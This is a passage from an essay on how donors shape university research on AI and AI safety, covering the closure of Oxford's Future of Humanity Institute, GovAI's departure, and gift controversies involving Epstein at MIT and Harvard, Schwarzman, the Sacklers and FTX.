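Governments also use targeted money for this purpose. NIH staff told Myers that they issued calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which the agency had no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of its mental health institute, said the reasons for such calls included opening up neglected fields and supporting risky work that might suffer in ordinary peer review. It would be odd to praise a public agency for this and condemn a foundation for doing the same with its own money, although an agency answers to a legislature and a foundation mostly answers to its founder.

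Governments have since taken up the donors' question. In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, which set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI could soon begin improving itself without human direction. Few ministers would have given such a speech when FHI opened in 2005. The donors who funded research on loss of control before it was respectable deserve credit for foresight.

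A prime minister's concern about loss of control shows that the subject deserved some money, but not that donors got the balance of topics right. It does not show whether the subject deserved a twentieth of the total or half, or how much should have gone to privacy, discrimination or the power of a few companies. Burnham's own proposals also cover incident disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use.

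When governments take up a subject that donors helped to put on the public agenda, their interest is not entirely independent evidence that the donors were right. Governments take advice from CSET, which was launched with Open Philanthropy's money. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* presents her research as treating familiar stories about AI as one of the things that determine how governments fund research. However, the rapid progress of AI has probably done more to persuade ministers than any think tank.

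The name of a field can affect which research gets funded. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include research on biased hiring software. But they find it in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk, including their tendency to describe the field's goal in terms of future catastrophes. A donor who announces a programme in "AI safety" may therefore exclude much research on AI's harms before anyone applies.

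### How to measure the effect

There seems to be no good estimate of how far donors have shifted university research on AI. A funder could make one possible by sharing its records of both successful and rejected applications. Researchers could then compare the work of applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with that of applicants who scored just below it, for, say, five years before and after the decision. The two groups should be much alike, since a slightly different panel might have reversed their places.

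Studies comparing grant winners with narrow losers would need to record the applicants' own subjects separately from the size of their groups. If winners devote more of their own papers to the donor's subject than the narrow losers do, the grant has kept them on it or moved them towards it. If both study the same subjects but the winners train three times as many students, the money has worked through selection, by enlarging the groups of the researchers chosen. The students' later jobs would show whether the effect lasts.

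Such a study needs a lot of applicants. Suppose that the share of a scholar's papers on the donor's subject has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that the researchers want to detect a difference of 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% level of significance, a simple comparison needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 10)² ≈ 141

people in each group. Several funders would probably have to pool years of records. Some of the most important grants would still be missing, because CHAI's founding grant grew out of conversations with Russell and not out of a ranked competition, so there was no narrow loser to compare him with.

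Comparing winners with losers could also understate a donor's influence. In Sweden, the losers moved towards the call's topic as much as the winners did, so a study of those two groups alone would have found no effect. Researchers could add a matched group of scholars who never applied, as Mancuso and Broström did. They would also have to track whether the losers later got money from another donor with the same interests, which is likely in a field with so few large funders. A funder could help by choosing among its borderline applicants at random.

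## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, although FHI had not spent a large part of its biggest grants. The most likely cause is a long dispute over administration with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had stopped FHI from hiring or raising money in 2020. Two better-known explanations, a racist email that FHI's director wrote in 1996 and the disgrace of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, involve scandals that broke after this freeze began.

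| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Nick Bostrom founds FHI |
| 2017–2018 | Open Philanthropy makes its first large grants and FHI grows quickly |
| 2020 | The philosophy faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| June 2021 | The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves FHI and Oxford |
| November 2022 | Bankman-Fried's companies collapse |
| 9 January 2023 | Bostrom apologises for the 1996 email |
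| 10 August 2023 | Oxford's inquiry into Bostrom ends |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

### An unusual tenant

James Martin wanted the school he founded at Oxford to bring together researchers from different disciplines, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*. FHI was part of that school but also belonged to the philosophy faculty, which handled its contracts and grants. The Martin School's funding ended in 2014, and the faculty was still doing this work when Open Philanthropy's much larger grants arrived.

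Most philosophers need only a salary, a library and time, but FHI was now also hiring specialists in AI and biological weapons and running a training programme for young researchers. In his history of the institute, Sandberg recalls that one of its administrators invented a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. This was the number needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about 15 hours of work, which is manageable for one grant, but FHI had many grants and posts to process.

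### What each side has said

FHI's staff wrote in a closing statement on its website that the institute had faced "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. They dated the freeze to 2020 and the decision on contracts to late 2023. Sandberg called it a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Oxford told reporters that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's important contribution to an emerging field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

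Oxford's statement would fit almost any reason for closing a centre. FHI's account is more specific, and Oxford does not seem to have disputed the dates, but it comes from people who lost their jobs. Sandberg is more convincing because he also criticises his own side. He thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. He admits that its members made serious missteps because they misjudged how people elsewhere in Oxford would take what they wrote. The faculty has published nothing comparable, so outsiders know its complaints mainly from FHI's members.

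Some of the missing detail comes from a less reliable source, an anonymous EA Forum post from March 2023 titled *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*. It blamed the breakdown on Bostrom's management, alleging that he had lost five to ten administrators in a decade by micromanaging them and had tried to get around the university's procedures. According to the post, the freeze was to last until FHI had resolved its administrative problems. If so, the faculty probably meant to make FHI fix those problems and did not yet plan to close it.

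Nobody in the forum thread produced a document to support these claims. However, several former members of FHI agreed that its administration was poor, including one who doubted that the institute could function without Bostrom. A colleague who worked closely with Bostrom from 2011 to 2015 called him visionary and "remarkably stubborn and difficult", but thought that FHI could not have existed under anyone less stubborn, because academics face constant pressure to do more ordinary work and keep committees happy. The colleague had also managed relations with the university and talked Bostrom out of ideas that would needlessly annoy it, and suggested appointing a second director to do the same.

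### Why did the freeze begin in 2020?

The COVID pandemic might explain why the freeze began in 2020, when many universities stopped hiring to save money, but not why it was still in place three years later. The freeze also seems to have applied only to FHI. A commenter in the same thread, who ran another effective altruism research organisation, pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was still hiring and holding events. GPI, which studied how to do the most good with limited resources, was also part of the philosophy faculty.

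Open Philanthropy also funded the Global Priorities Institute. If the faculty had objected to that donor or to effective altruism itself, it would presumably have frozen both institutes.

A poor intellectual fit is harder to rule out. GPI published fairly conventional philosophy and economics, while FHI's papers included "Eternity in Six Hours", about how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Some philosophers may have doubted that such work belonged in their faculty. But FHI had studied such questions for about fifteen years with the university's support, and a commenter who claimed inside knowledge said its choice of research had very little to do with the dispute.

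The bigger change was FHI's growth. A few people with strange ideas need few contracts, but an institute with dozens of staff, several disciplines and donors who wanted to move quickly created a lot of work for a small office. The poor fit probably mattered more because of this work than because anyone disliked the ideas.

### How a freeze empties a centre

A department of permanent professors can survive a hiring freeze for years, but a centre on soft money may not. Suppose that a centre has 40 people, that a quarter of them leave each year as contracts end or better jobs come up, and that it cannot replace them. After four years it has

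40 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 13 people.

FHI shrank gradually before Oxford closed it. By March 2023, its programme for young researchers had ended, its website listed no support staff, and its last full-time biosecurity researcher had recently resigned, according to *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*. One commenter wrote that the difficulty of hiring people and renewing contracts was "de facto sunsetting the organization". The faculty made its formal decision to close the institute only months later.

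FHI had already lost a research group by then. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, became independent in June 2021, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The anonymous author thought the freeze was partly responsible. The group gave a different reason in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had the opportunity to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford said he could not hold both jobs, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his university appointment. The group had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because it expected much less administration. Most of its members also already worked elsewhere.

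GovAI probably left when it did because of Dafoe's job, and the freeze gave it less reason to look for a way to stay. The faculty had frozen hiring and fundraising, and GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in the annual report for 2021 that leaving Oxford had given the group more flexibility in both.

Oxford's refusal to let Dafoe hold both jobs prevented an employee of a technology company from leading a university centre that studied how to regulate such companies, even if it may also look like more bureaucracy. After GovAI announced that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader, a reader asked how this would affect its work on regulation. The group replied that it had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest. It later published rules for this and stated on its website that it did not take money from private companies.

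### The email and the cryptocurrency scandal

In January 2023 Bostrom published *Apology for an Old Email*, in which he repudiated a message he had sent to a mailing list as a student. He had claimed in the email that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting, but left it to others to debate whether genes play any role in differences in cognitive ability between groups. Many readers thought that leaving that question open made the apology worse.

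Oxford opened an investigation, as The Oxford Blue's *Investigation launched into Oxford don’s racist email* reported. The investigation ended in August. In the passage Bostrom has published from their letter, the investigators told him they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose the passage and omitted part of it, so the full letter may have been more critical.

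The scandal over the email cannot explain the freeze, which started more than two years before Bostrom's apology. It is also unlikely to have been the formal ground for the closure, because the inquiry had ended in Bostrom's favour before the faculty made its decision. But it may have made FHI harder to rescue. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared a building with FHI, condemned Bostrom's words, and the biosecurity researcher who resigned cited his attitude to social justice. A commenter in the forum thread had heard that Bostrom might have been willing to step down as director before the apology but was less likely to do so afterwards. If this hearsay is true, the scandal made the simplest compromise less likely.

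Open Philanthropy might also have put pressure on Oxford or FHI. The thread's anonymous author would have been "amazed" if the funder had not raised the matter with FHI, but this was a guess. Nothing public suggests that Open Philanthropy asked Oxford to close the institute.

Bankman-Fried is an even less likely cause of the freeze, because FHI had been unable to hire normally since 2020. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). Its collapse left researchers at several leading universities without money they had been promised, but there seems to be no evidence that FHI relied on the fund. The scandal embarrassed effective altruism and may have made Oxford less patient with FHI, although GPI was also associated with the movement and outlived FHI.

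### What does a university control when a donor pays?

Even when a donor funds every salary at a centre, the university employs the staff and decides whether to renew their contracts. Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* allows a department to offer a fixed-term post because the work depends on an outside grant. At least four months before the contract ends, the department must consider alternatives to ending it. It then consults the employee, who can suggest ways to continue the post. Staff with two years' service can get help finding another job at Oxford, and redundancy pay if they do not find one.

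Departments are supposed to review contracts a year before they end so that there is time to find new money. This is fairly considerate to a person whose grant has run out, but it assumes that the person is free to look for another. At FHI, the faculty that decided on renewals had also frozen fundraising, so a researcher could not save a post in the usual way, by winning a grant, unless the faculty lifted its own ban. The grounds the faculty gave for ending the last contracts are not publicly known.

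Oxford also decides which gifts to accept. Christ Church's *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* reproduces the university's guidelines, which the college adopted in May 2020. Under these guidelines, once Oxford has approved a donor, it normally assumes that it will accept the donor's next gift unless something relevant has changed. Open Philanthropy should therefore have had little trouble giving to Oxford again. But the freeze applied to the institute, and the guidelines do not give a centre the right to seek money against its faculty's wishes.

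The University of Oxford's *Donor Charter* (2024), updated three months after FHI closed, lets donors insist on little. Oxford manages the search and selection for posts that donors fund. It warns that its academic priorities will change, and says it will then discuss other uses for a restricted gift with the donor. Since August 2024 it has also taken 2.5% of each gift, up to £250,000. This charge supports its work with donors and alumni, so a similar charge in 2018 would not have paid for the administrators that the philosophy faculty lacked.

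Oxford's control over office space gave it less power over FHI than it would have had over a laboratory. GovAI was still in the same building as FHI after GovAI left the university. The Oxford name was harder to replace than office space, because it made policymakers and other academics more willing to listen to unusual ideas about human extinction.

### Independence or interference?

An Oxford spokesperson told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that donors have no influence over how the university's academics carry out their research. FHI's history suggests that donors also cannot keep an Oxford centre open just by paying for it. The university closed an institute that had attracted more than $20 million from one funder, and must have known that this could discourage future gifts. If a university had to keep a centre for as long as somebody was willing to pay, the donor would decide what the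 university studied. On this view, Oxford was exercising its academic independence.

FHI's supporters can reply that independence from donors is of little use to researchers whose own faculty stops their work. FHI's researchers had published influential work and had donors who had been willing to fund more, but they could no longer continue at Oxford, and the university published no finding that their research was bad. The faculty could let their contracts end without dismissing anyone, so the staff had no equivalent of the hearing that the AAUP had demanded for dismissed professors in 1915.

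Which view is right depends on the faculty's motive. Academic freedom protects scholars from punishment for what they study or publish, but it does not entitle them to a centre of their own, especially if it is badly run. The accusation of censorship is weak because no public document shows that the faculty objected to FHI's conclusions, and Oxford has let other researchers pursue many of the same questions.

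It is easier to argue that Oxford was unfair. Junior researchers who had no part in the quarrel lost the chance of a longer career at FHI because of it. Oxford could perhaps have appointed a new director or moved the institute to another part of the university, such as the Martin School. It has never explained its decision in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether it seriously tried either.

### The closure of the Global Priorities Institute

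In 2023 Bostrom's critics could cite GPI as proof that a centre with close ties to effective altruism could maintain a good relationship with Oxford. GPI closed in 2025. Neither the university nor the institute seems to have published a detailed explanation, so it is unclear whether GPI closed for the same reason as FHI.

GPI may have closed for several reasons. Its founders had started to move to other work, including William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had joined a new research group outside the university. Donors may have come to prefer faster-moving organisations as AI advanced, or the faculty may have tired of hosting centres that depended on outside money. There is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations. GPI's closure makes it less likely that a better director alone could have given FHI a long future at Oxford. The critics may still have been right about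 FHI's management, however, since GPI was still hiring when FHI could not.

### From the university to nonprofits

Many of the people who had led the two institutes were working outside Oxford by 2026. Bostrom is now director of research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded, according to *Media resources and contact information*. A forum comment, *Nick Bostrom’s website now lists him as “Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative”*, traced the initiative's registration as a company to August 2023, the month Oxford's inquiry ended and some time before the faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts. People close to Bostrom were apparently preparing to work outside Oxford before they had to. Sandberg now has a research page, *Anders Sandberg*, at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

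MacAskill's group, Forethought, started in mid-2024 and studies how society should prepare for very rapid progress in AI. Its launch announcement, *Forethought*, named FHI as one of its inspirations. The group wants to stay small, is open to "weird" ideas, and promises senior researchers that they can choose their own questions and publish freely. At the time, it had enough money from two wealthy donors to last until about March 2026 and was looking for another $1 million to $2 million. It presumably found some, because Forethought's page *William MacAskill* lists an article from June 2026.

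No faculty can freeze Forethought's hiring, but the group might have had to shrink if one of its two original donors had lost interest. Its researchers' freedom to publish depends on a promise from their managers, while a professor with a permanent post at Oxford has much stronger protection. Most of FHI's researchers were on temporary contracts and never had that protection, so they gave up less by leaving.

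GovAI's early years show a similar exchange. It raised $3.8 million as it left Oxford, according to Garfinkel. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, according to EA Forum, which also lists a little more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's share of that list is

3 ÷ (3 + 0.6 + 0.17) ≈ 80%.

The list may be incomplete, but GovAI still depended on one large funder. Ajeya Cotra, one of the five members of its new advisory board, worked for Open Philanthropy. There is no sign that she used the position improperly, and she knew the subject well. But a university would normally have had its own officers between a centre and its main donor, and a new nonprofit has to create that separation itself.

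GovAI also removed one donor's name from its annual report because the donor wanted to be anonymous. It told a reader that the donor was a nonprofit with money from outside the AI industry, which outsiders cannot check. Leaving Oxford has otherwise gone well for GovAI. Garfinkel still leads it, and its *Team* page lists at least 20 people.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been at FHI, stayed at Oxford. He is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and sits on GovAI's board, according to the initiative's page *Dr Toby Ord*. Oxford had predicted that researchers elsewhere in the university would continue FHI's work, and to some extent they have, at the Oxford Martin School, which provided the money that started FHI.

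### What Cambridge did differently

Cambridge was reorganising its own centres while Oxford was preparing to close FHI. Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity on 21 November 2023, according to the university's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. The institute brought CSER and CFI together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems as well as studying them. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Launch of the Institute for Technology and Humanity* described the institute as an umbrella under which the centres would continue their own work. In July 2026 all three centres were still open, and the institute was still announcing new projects.

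Cambridge's centres were useful to the university in a way that FHI had not been. CFI already ran a master's course in AI ethics, the first in Britain, and had just launched another. If Cambridge closed the centre, it would have to find somebody else to teach those students. The new institute also belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, which is much larger than a philosophy faculty and so probably has more administrators to handle large grants.

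The same arrangement might not have saved FHI. Cambridge's centres had grown more slowly and, as far as is publicly known, had not fallen out with their hosts as FHI had. An umbrella institute can also add to the friction Sandberg complained about, because a centre's director may need approval from both the institute and the school before hiring anyone.

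## Should a university take money from a discredited or divisive donor?

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to sex crimes involving a minor, had given money to Harvard and MIT before his conviction. Afterwards, Harvard refused further gifts, but MIT accepted another $750,000 and kept his name off its donor lists. He continued to visit professors at both universities for years.

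### Epstein's gifts to MIT

In 2019, after the press reported Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to MIT, the university's governing body hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) lists ten gifts between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000 in total. The first, of $100,000, supported the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The other nine, made after Epstein's conviction, provided $525,000 for the Media Lab, which Joichi Ito directed, and $225,000 for Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering and physics.

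Other institutions had turned Epstein down since his conviction, so he began the second series of donations with a test. In 2012 he sent $100,000 for Lloyd's research in two equal gifts, to see "if the line jingles". MIT took the money, and its president, Rafael Reif, signed a thank-you letter, one of about 500 he signed each year. Braceras and colleagues concluded that Lloyd had deliberately kept Epstein's record from MIT. According to MIT's *Decision on Professor Seth Lloyd*, a later panel did not find that Lloyd had tried to evade vetting or hide the donor's name, but it agreed that he had failed to reveal crucial information about Epstein's background.

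Senior administrators first faced the question in June 2013, after Epstein sent Ito an unsolicited $100,000. Jeffrey Newton, the head of fundraising, planned to return it. Ito objected, and Newton agreed on a compromise with the general counsel, Gregory Morgan, and the treasurer, Israel Ruiz. MIT would keep the money and accept more, as long as each gift was fairly small, unrestricted and anonymous. Nobody the investigators interviewed could remember MIT making another donor anonymous on its own initiative.

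The conditions did not hold, and by December 2014 Ruiz was telling Ito that gifts below $10 million would be acceptable. Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at once, but that was his choice. The gifts were not all unrestricted either, since $300,000 supported the research of Joscha Bach, who worked on AI and whom Epstein had introduced to Ito. The Media Lab hired Bach in large part because Epstein subsidised the cost. Bach may well have deserved the post, but Epstein influenced the appointment without the committee seats or contract terms that the Koch Foundation had needed.

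Epstein's donations stayed anonymous only until he chose to publicize them. His websites advertised his support for MIT, and his foundation claimed credit for projects he had not funded, including one that taught young children to program. When a Reuters reporter asked about the connection in 2015, the Media Lab denied the false claims but did not volunteer that it had taken his money for other work.

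Braceras and colleagues found that the three administrators had acted in good faith and had broken no policy, because MIT had none on controversial donors. They also found that Reif did not know about the gifts at the time, but this is less certain. Reif had written "Epstein – Joi Ito" on the agenda of a meeting in April 2015 and could not later say why, and in August 2019 he emailed Ruiz that he remembered conversations about the gifts. The investigators concluded that any such discussion must have been too brief to tell him what Epstein had done.

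### Harvard's refusal

Harvard had taken far more from Epstein, but it stopped sooner. *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein's Connections to Harvard*, which the university's president, Lawrence Bacow, released in 2020, puts the total at $9.1 million between 1998 and 2008. The largest gift, $6.5 million in 2003, helped create the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, led by the mathematician Martin Nowak. Drew Faust, then president, decided in 2008 that Harvard should accept nothing more from Epstein. Several professors asked for a change of policy in 2013, but the dean, Michael Smith, refused because taking the money would conflict with Harvard's efforts against sexual assault.

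Epstein also obtained an academic title before the ban. He had given $200,000 to support the work of Stephen Kosslyn, who chaired the psychology department, and in 2005 Kosslyn recommended him as a Visiting Fellow, a position for independent researchers. Harvard's inquiry concluded that Epstein was not qualified for the post or the course of study he had proposed. Harvard did not ask about conflicts of interest in the application process, and Kosslyn did not mention the gifts in his paperwork.

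The ban covered Epstein's money but little else. He visited the offices of Nowak's program more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018, mostly to talk to well-known academics. Harvard's fundraisers knew he was encouraging other people to give and did nothing to discourage him. When Nowak needed more money, Epstein introduced him to Leon Black, the head of the private equity firm Apollo, according to Axios' *“The Leon Black route” at Harvard* (2020). The donors Epstein introduced told the inquiry that they had decided for themselves to give and had given their own money. Harvard found nothing to contradict them, but it had no policy on such introductions and recommended adopting one.

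### What the newer documents add

In January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages on Epstein. Emails described in The Tech's *New emails show Epstein's ties to MIT donations from Bill Gates* (2026) appear to confirm that he helped to arrange an anonymous $5 million gift from Black to MIT's Media Lab, as he had helped to arrange gifts to Harvard. The lab's head of development suggested that Ito have Epstein ask Black whether he wanted public credit. When a payment was due, Ito forwarded to Epstein a question from MIT about sending a reminder. Black's gift was nearly seven times the total that Epstein himself gave MIT after his conviction.

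The evidence about Bill Gates is weaker. His representatives assured the 2020 investigators that his support was completely independent of Epstein, but in 2014 one of his advisers had told Epstein when to expect a transfer to MIT. The emails show that Epstein was involved in discussions of the gift, but not that Gates gave because of him.

| | MIT | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein's gifts before his 2008 conviction | $100,000 | $9.2m |
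| His gifts after it | $750,000 | None, according to Harvard |
| Gifts from Leon Black that he helped to arrange | $5m | $7m |
| Visits after his conviction | At least 9 | More than 40 |
| Academic title | None known | Visiting Fellow, 2005–2006 |

Jamie Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has disputed Harvard's account, telling the university in a letter that its 2020 inquiry missed a series of gifts Epstein made after the ban. But the later gifts to Harvard that Raskin describes in most detail came from Black, and his source for them is Harvard's own report. He also alleges that Harvard's fundraisers encouraged Epstein's efforts, a more serious charge than failing to discourage them.

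Harvard opened a new review in November 2025 and extended it to donors in February 2026. Fortune's *Larry Summers to resign from Harvard with Epstein ties under review* (2026) reports that Summers, a former president of the university, announced that month that he would resign from teaching there. Harvard also put Nowak on leave for a second time. The Tech's *MIT to “monitor” the release of Epstein files before probe decision* (2026) reports that MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, said in February that MIT was not running its own investigation and that it was too early to decide how to proceed.

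### Lessig's case for anonymous gifts

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a friend of Ito's, defended part of MIT's approach in an essay in September 2019. He sorted donors into four groups. The first, which included popular musicians, made their money in ways hardly anyone objects to. The second, which included the founders of large technology companies, made it in ways that people argue about. The third had committed crimes unconnected with their wealth, and Lessig thought Epstein belonged in this group. The fourth had grown rich by doing serious harm.

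Lessig argued that a university should not help people in the last two groups to repair their reputations. Their money can fund the same research as anyone else's, but a public gift also makes them look respectable, so he thought that any gift a university did accept from them should be anonymous. On this view, MIT's secrecy was the most defensible part of what it did. Lessig still thought that MIT should have refused Epstein's money, because the gift might become public and would then hurt victims of abuse.

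Hiding a donor from the public usually means hiding the donor from colleagues too, including those who might object. In 2016 Robert Millard, the chairman of MIT's governing body, asked for the university's files on Epstein. The fundraiser who looked found the word "anonymous" but no record of any gifts, and she learned of them only in 2019. MIT's Executive Committee later concluded that relabelling the gifts as anonymous had prevented all but a few people from seeing how much Epstein had given.

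Some junior staff knew more than the chairman did, because they had to schedule Epstein's meetings. Braceras and colleagues heard that people in the Media Lab called him "Voldemort", and that one assistant disliked arranging his appointments because she had read about his crimes. A student who had helped to prepare a present was upset to learn that it was for Epstein. Staff had warned Ito about Epstein since 2013, but Ito stopped inviting him to the lab only after more complaints in late 2017. The secrecy protected MIT's reputation for a while, but it burdened people who had little power to refuse.

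The donor can also use the connection in private. Lessig's argument works best for a donor who wants a name on a building. Epstein did eventually want his name on a gift. His 2014 trust made MIT a last-resort beneficiary and called the gift "The Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund", according to The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026). In the meantime, public anonymity did not stop him from gaining the company of scientists and billionaires, each of whom could take the others' presence as a sign that he was acceptable. Ito told the investigators that Epstein's well-known friends had helped to convince him.

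A university could adopt a stricter version of Lessig's proposal and hide the donor's identity even from the recipients. Epstein gave $25,000 to women's rugby at Harvard in 2004, before his first arrest, and the club's president at the time first heard his name in connection with the gift in 2019, according to Athletic Business' *Harvard Reportedly Concealed $25K Donation From Jeffrey Epstein to Women's Rugby Program*. Recipients who do not know who the donor is cannot reward him with invitations or jobs for his friends. But research gifts rarely work this way, because the person who will spend the money is often the one who asked for it. A donor like Epstein would probably also lose interest if he could not meet the scientists. The strict version is sound but would raise very little money, and MIT tried something close to the loose version.

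In 2017, Morgan told colleagues to assume, when judging the risk to MIT's reputation, that everything would eventually become public. If so, a university should take only money it would be willing to defend in public, which makes anonymity much less necessary.

### Disputed business and politics

In 2019 academics and students at Oxford protested in an open letter against the university's decision to accept money from Stephen Schwarzman for its humanities centre. Critics objected to his support for Donald Trump and to the conduct of his firm, Blackstone. A United Nations housing expert had accused Blackstone of pushing up rents and evicting tenants, and campaigners had linked one of its investments to deforestation in Brazil. Blackstone rejected both charges. Oxford replied that the gift had passed its usual checks and would support a great deal of work in the humanities.

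At MIT, students and some staff objected to the launch of the Schwarzman College of Computing in February 2019 because of donor Stephen Schwarzman's ties to Trump and to the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, and because Henry Kissinger had been invited to speak. MIT went ahead. That month MIT's president, Rafael Reif, had also decided, after a review of the university's Saudi connections, to let professors judge for themselves whether to keep Saudi sponsors.

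A criminal conviction gives a university a stronger reason to refuse a gift than a political disagreement does, because a court has already heard the evidence and the defence, and the university does not have to judge the case itself. Colleagues will always disagree about rents or a presidential candidate. If a university refused every donor whose politics offended part of its faculty, it would have to refuse both Schwarzman, who gives to Republicans, and Dustin Moskovitz, who has given heavily to Democrats. Such a policy would leave little private money for AI centres.

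Convictions are an imperfect guide, though. The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which pleaded guilty to federal crimes over its marketing of the painkiller OxyContin, but prosecutors did not charge the family members. Oxford removed the Sackler name from its buildings in 2023 and kept the money for its original purposes. On Lessig's view, the Sacklers are worse donors than Epstein because their fortune came from the harmful conduct itself.

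When a university names a building after a living person, damaging facts about that person may emerge later, and the name may be hard to remove. Leslie Wexner, a retail magnate, employed Epstein as a financial adviser for decades. He denies any part in Epstein's crimes and says that Epstein deceived him and stole from him. Wexner gave Harvard more than $142 million, including $35 million to put his family's name on a building at the Kennedy School, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Weinstein Forms Harvard Kennedy School Working Group to ‘Contextualize’ Wexner-Epstein Ties* (2026). In June 2026 the university rejected a request to rename the building, citing its "legal obligations". In November the school's dean appointed a working group to suggest how to acknowledge the connection instead.

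With a donor like Schwarzman, the more practical worry is a conflict of interest. Since his gifts, Blackstone has become one of the world's largest owners of data centres, which AI companies rent. An Oxford philosopher who argues for strict limits on AI is therefore arguing, in a small way, against the interests of the man who paid for the building. Readers can allow for this because his gift is public, but they could not if it were anonymous. Anonymity makes most sense for a donor who wants to repair a reputation and has no stake in the findings, and least for one whose business the research might affect.

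### When the money has to go back

A donor can look respectable when the gift arrives and later turn out to have had no right to the money. Between November 2021 and May 2022, Stanford received about $5.5 million, mostly for pandemic research, from the charitable foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and from related companies. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In September 2023, Stanford said that it would return all the money.

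Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can recover what it gave away in the two years before its bankruptcy if it was already insolvent and did not receive fair value in return. State laws often allow recovery of gifts made up to about four years earlier. A buyer who paid a fair price in good faith has a defence, but a university that received a gift paid nothing for it. The law protects modest charitable gifts by individuals from some of these claims, but not gifts by companies. The moral case for returning a gift is similar, because money that a company took from its customers did not belong to it.

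Better screening would probably not have helped Stanford. Professional investors had put about $1.8 billion into FTX, and they had more reason than a university to examine its accounts. Stanford, with an endowment of more than $36 billion, could repay easily, but a centre that relies on temporary funding would probably have spent most of the gift already. Harvard found in 2020 that only $200,937 of Epstein's $9.2 million in gifts remained unspent, and gave that to two charities for victims of trafficking and sexual assault. If a court had required Harvard to return the full amount, it would have needed other funds to cover the rest.

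### How donation committees decide

Fundraising staff at Oxford and Cambridge first research the donor, and a central committee considers large or difficult cases. Under Cambridge's published guidelines, reviewers consider whether there is reputable evidence that the money came from tax evasion, fraud or breaches of human rights, or from activity that suppressed or falsified academic research. They also consider whether the gift would limit freedom of inquiry, create a conflict of interest or damage the university's reputation. Oxford's committee includes people from outside the university and weighs legal, ethical and reputational problems.

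Staff can look up whether a donor has committed a crime or fraud, at least once somebody has exposed it. Reputation is vaguer, and a committee that gives it too much weight may end up asking only whether anyone will find out about the gift. The three administrators at MIT did consider reputation but, according to Braceras and colleagues, gave too little thought to what the gifts would mean for people at MIT who had suffered sexual assault.

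A committee is also of little use if nobody sends it the hard cases. MIT set up a Gift Policy Committee in 2007, but it met irregularly, discussed several draft policies that MIT never adopted, and did not review Epstein's gifts. In 2015 MIT moved the official responsible for accepting gifts from the fundraising office to the treasurer's office, apparently to avoid a conflict of interest. This was sensible, but the treasurer, Ruiz, continued to approve money from Epstein until 2018.

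Kornbluth told The Tech that MIT now has a gift acceptance committee and checks donors at several levels, including its senior leadership. She said it had turned down "significant" gifts, but did not give a number. Oxford and Cambridge do not seem to publish regular figures for refusals either. Outsiders can also see less about MIT's funding than they used to, because in June 2025 it stopped publishing the Brown Book, which listed what its main research sponsors paid. A spokesperson said the change brought MIT's reports into line with typical practice.

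A count of refusals would be hard to interpret. A committee that refuses almost nothing may be too lenient, or it may work with fundraisers who drop bad prospects early. Outsiders would need to know how many donors the staff had rejected before the committee met, and why. In September 2016, for example, an employee in MIT's fundraising office advised colleagues not to invite Jeffrey Epstein to a reception for donors in New York. The employee showed better judgment than senior administrators had, but no committee would have recorded the advice as a refusal. In February 2019, MIT Media Lab staff began returning $25,000 of Epstein's money before they had asked the lab's director, Joi Ito.

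## Which safeguards protect independence, and do they work?

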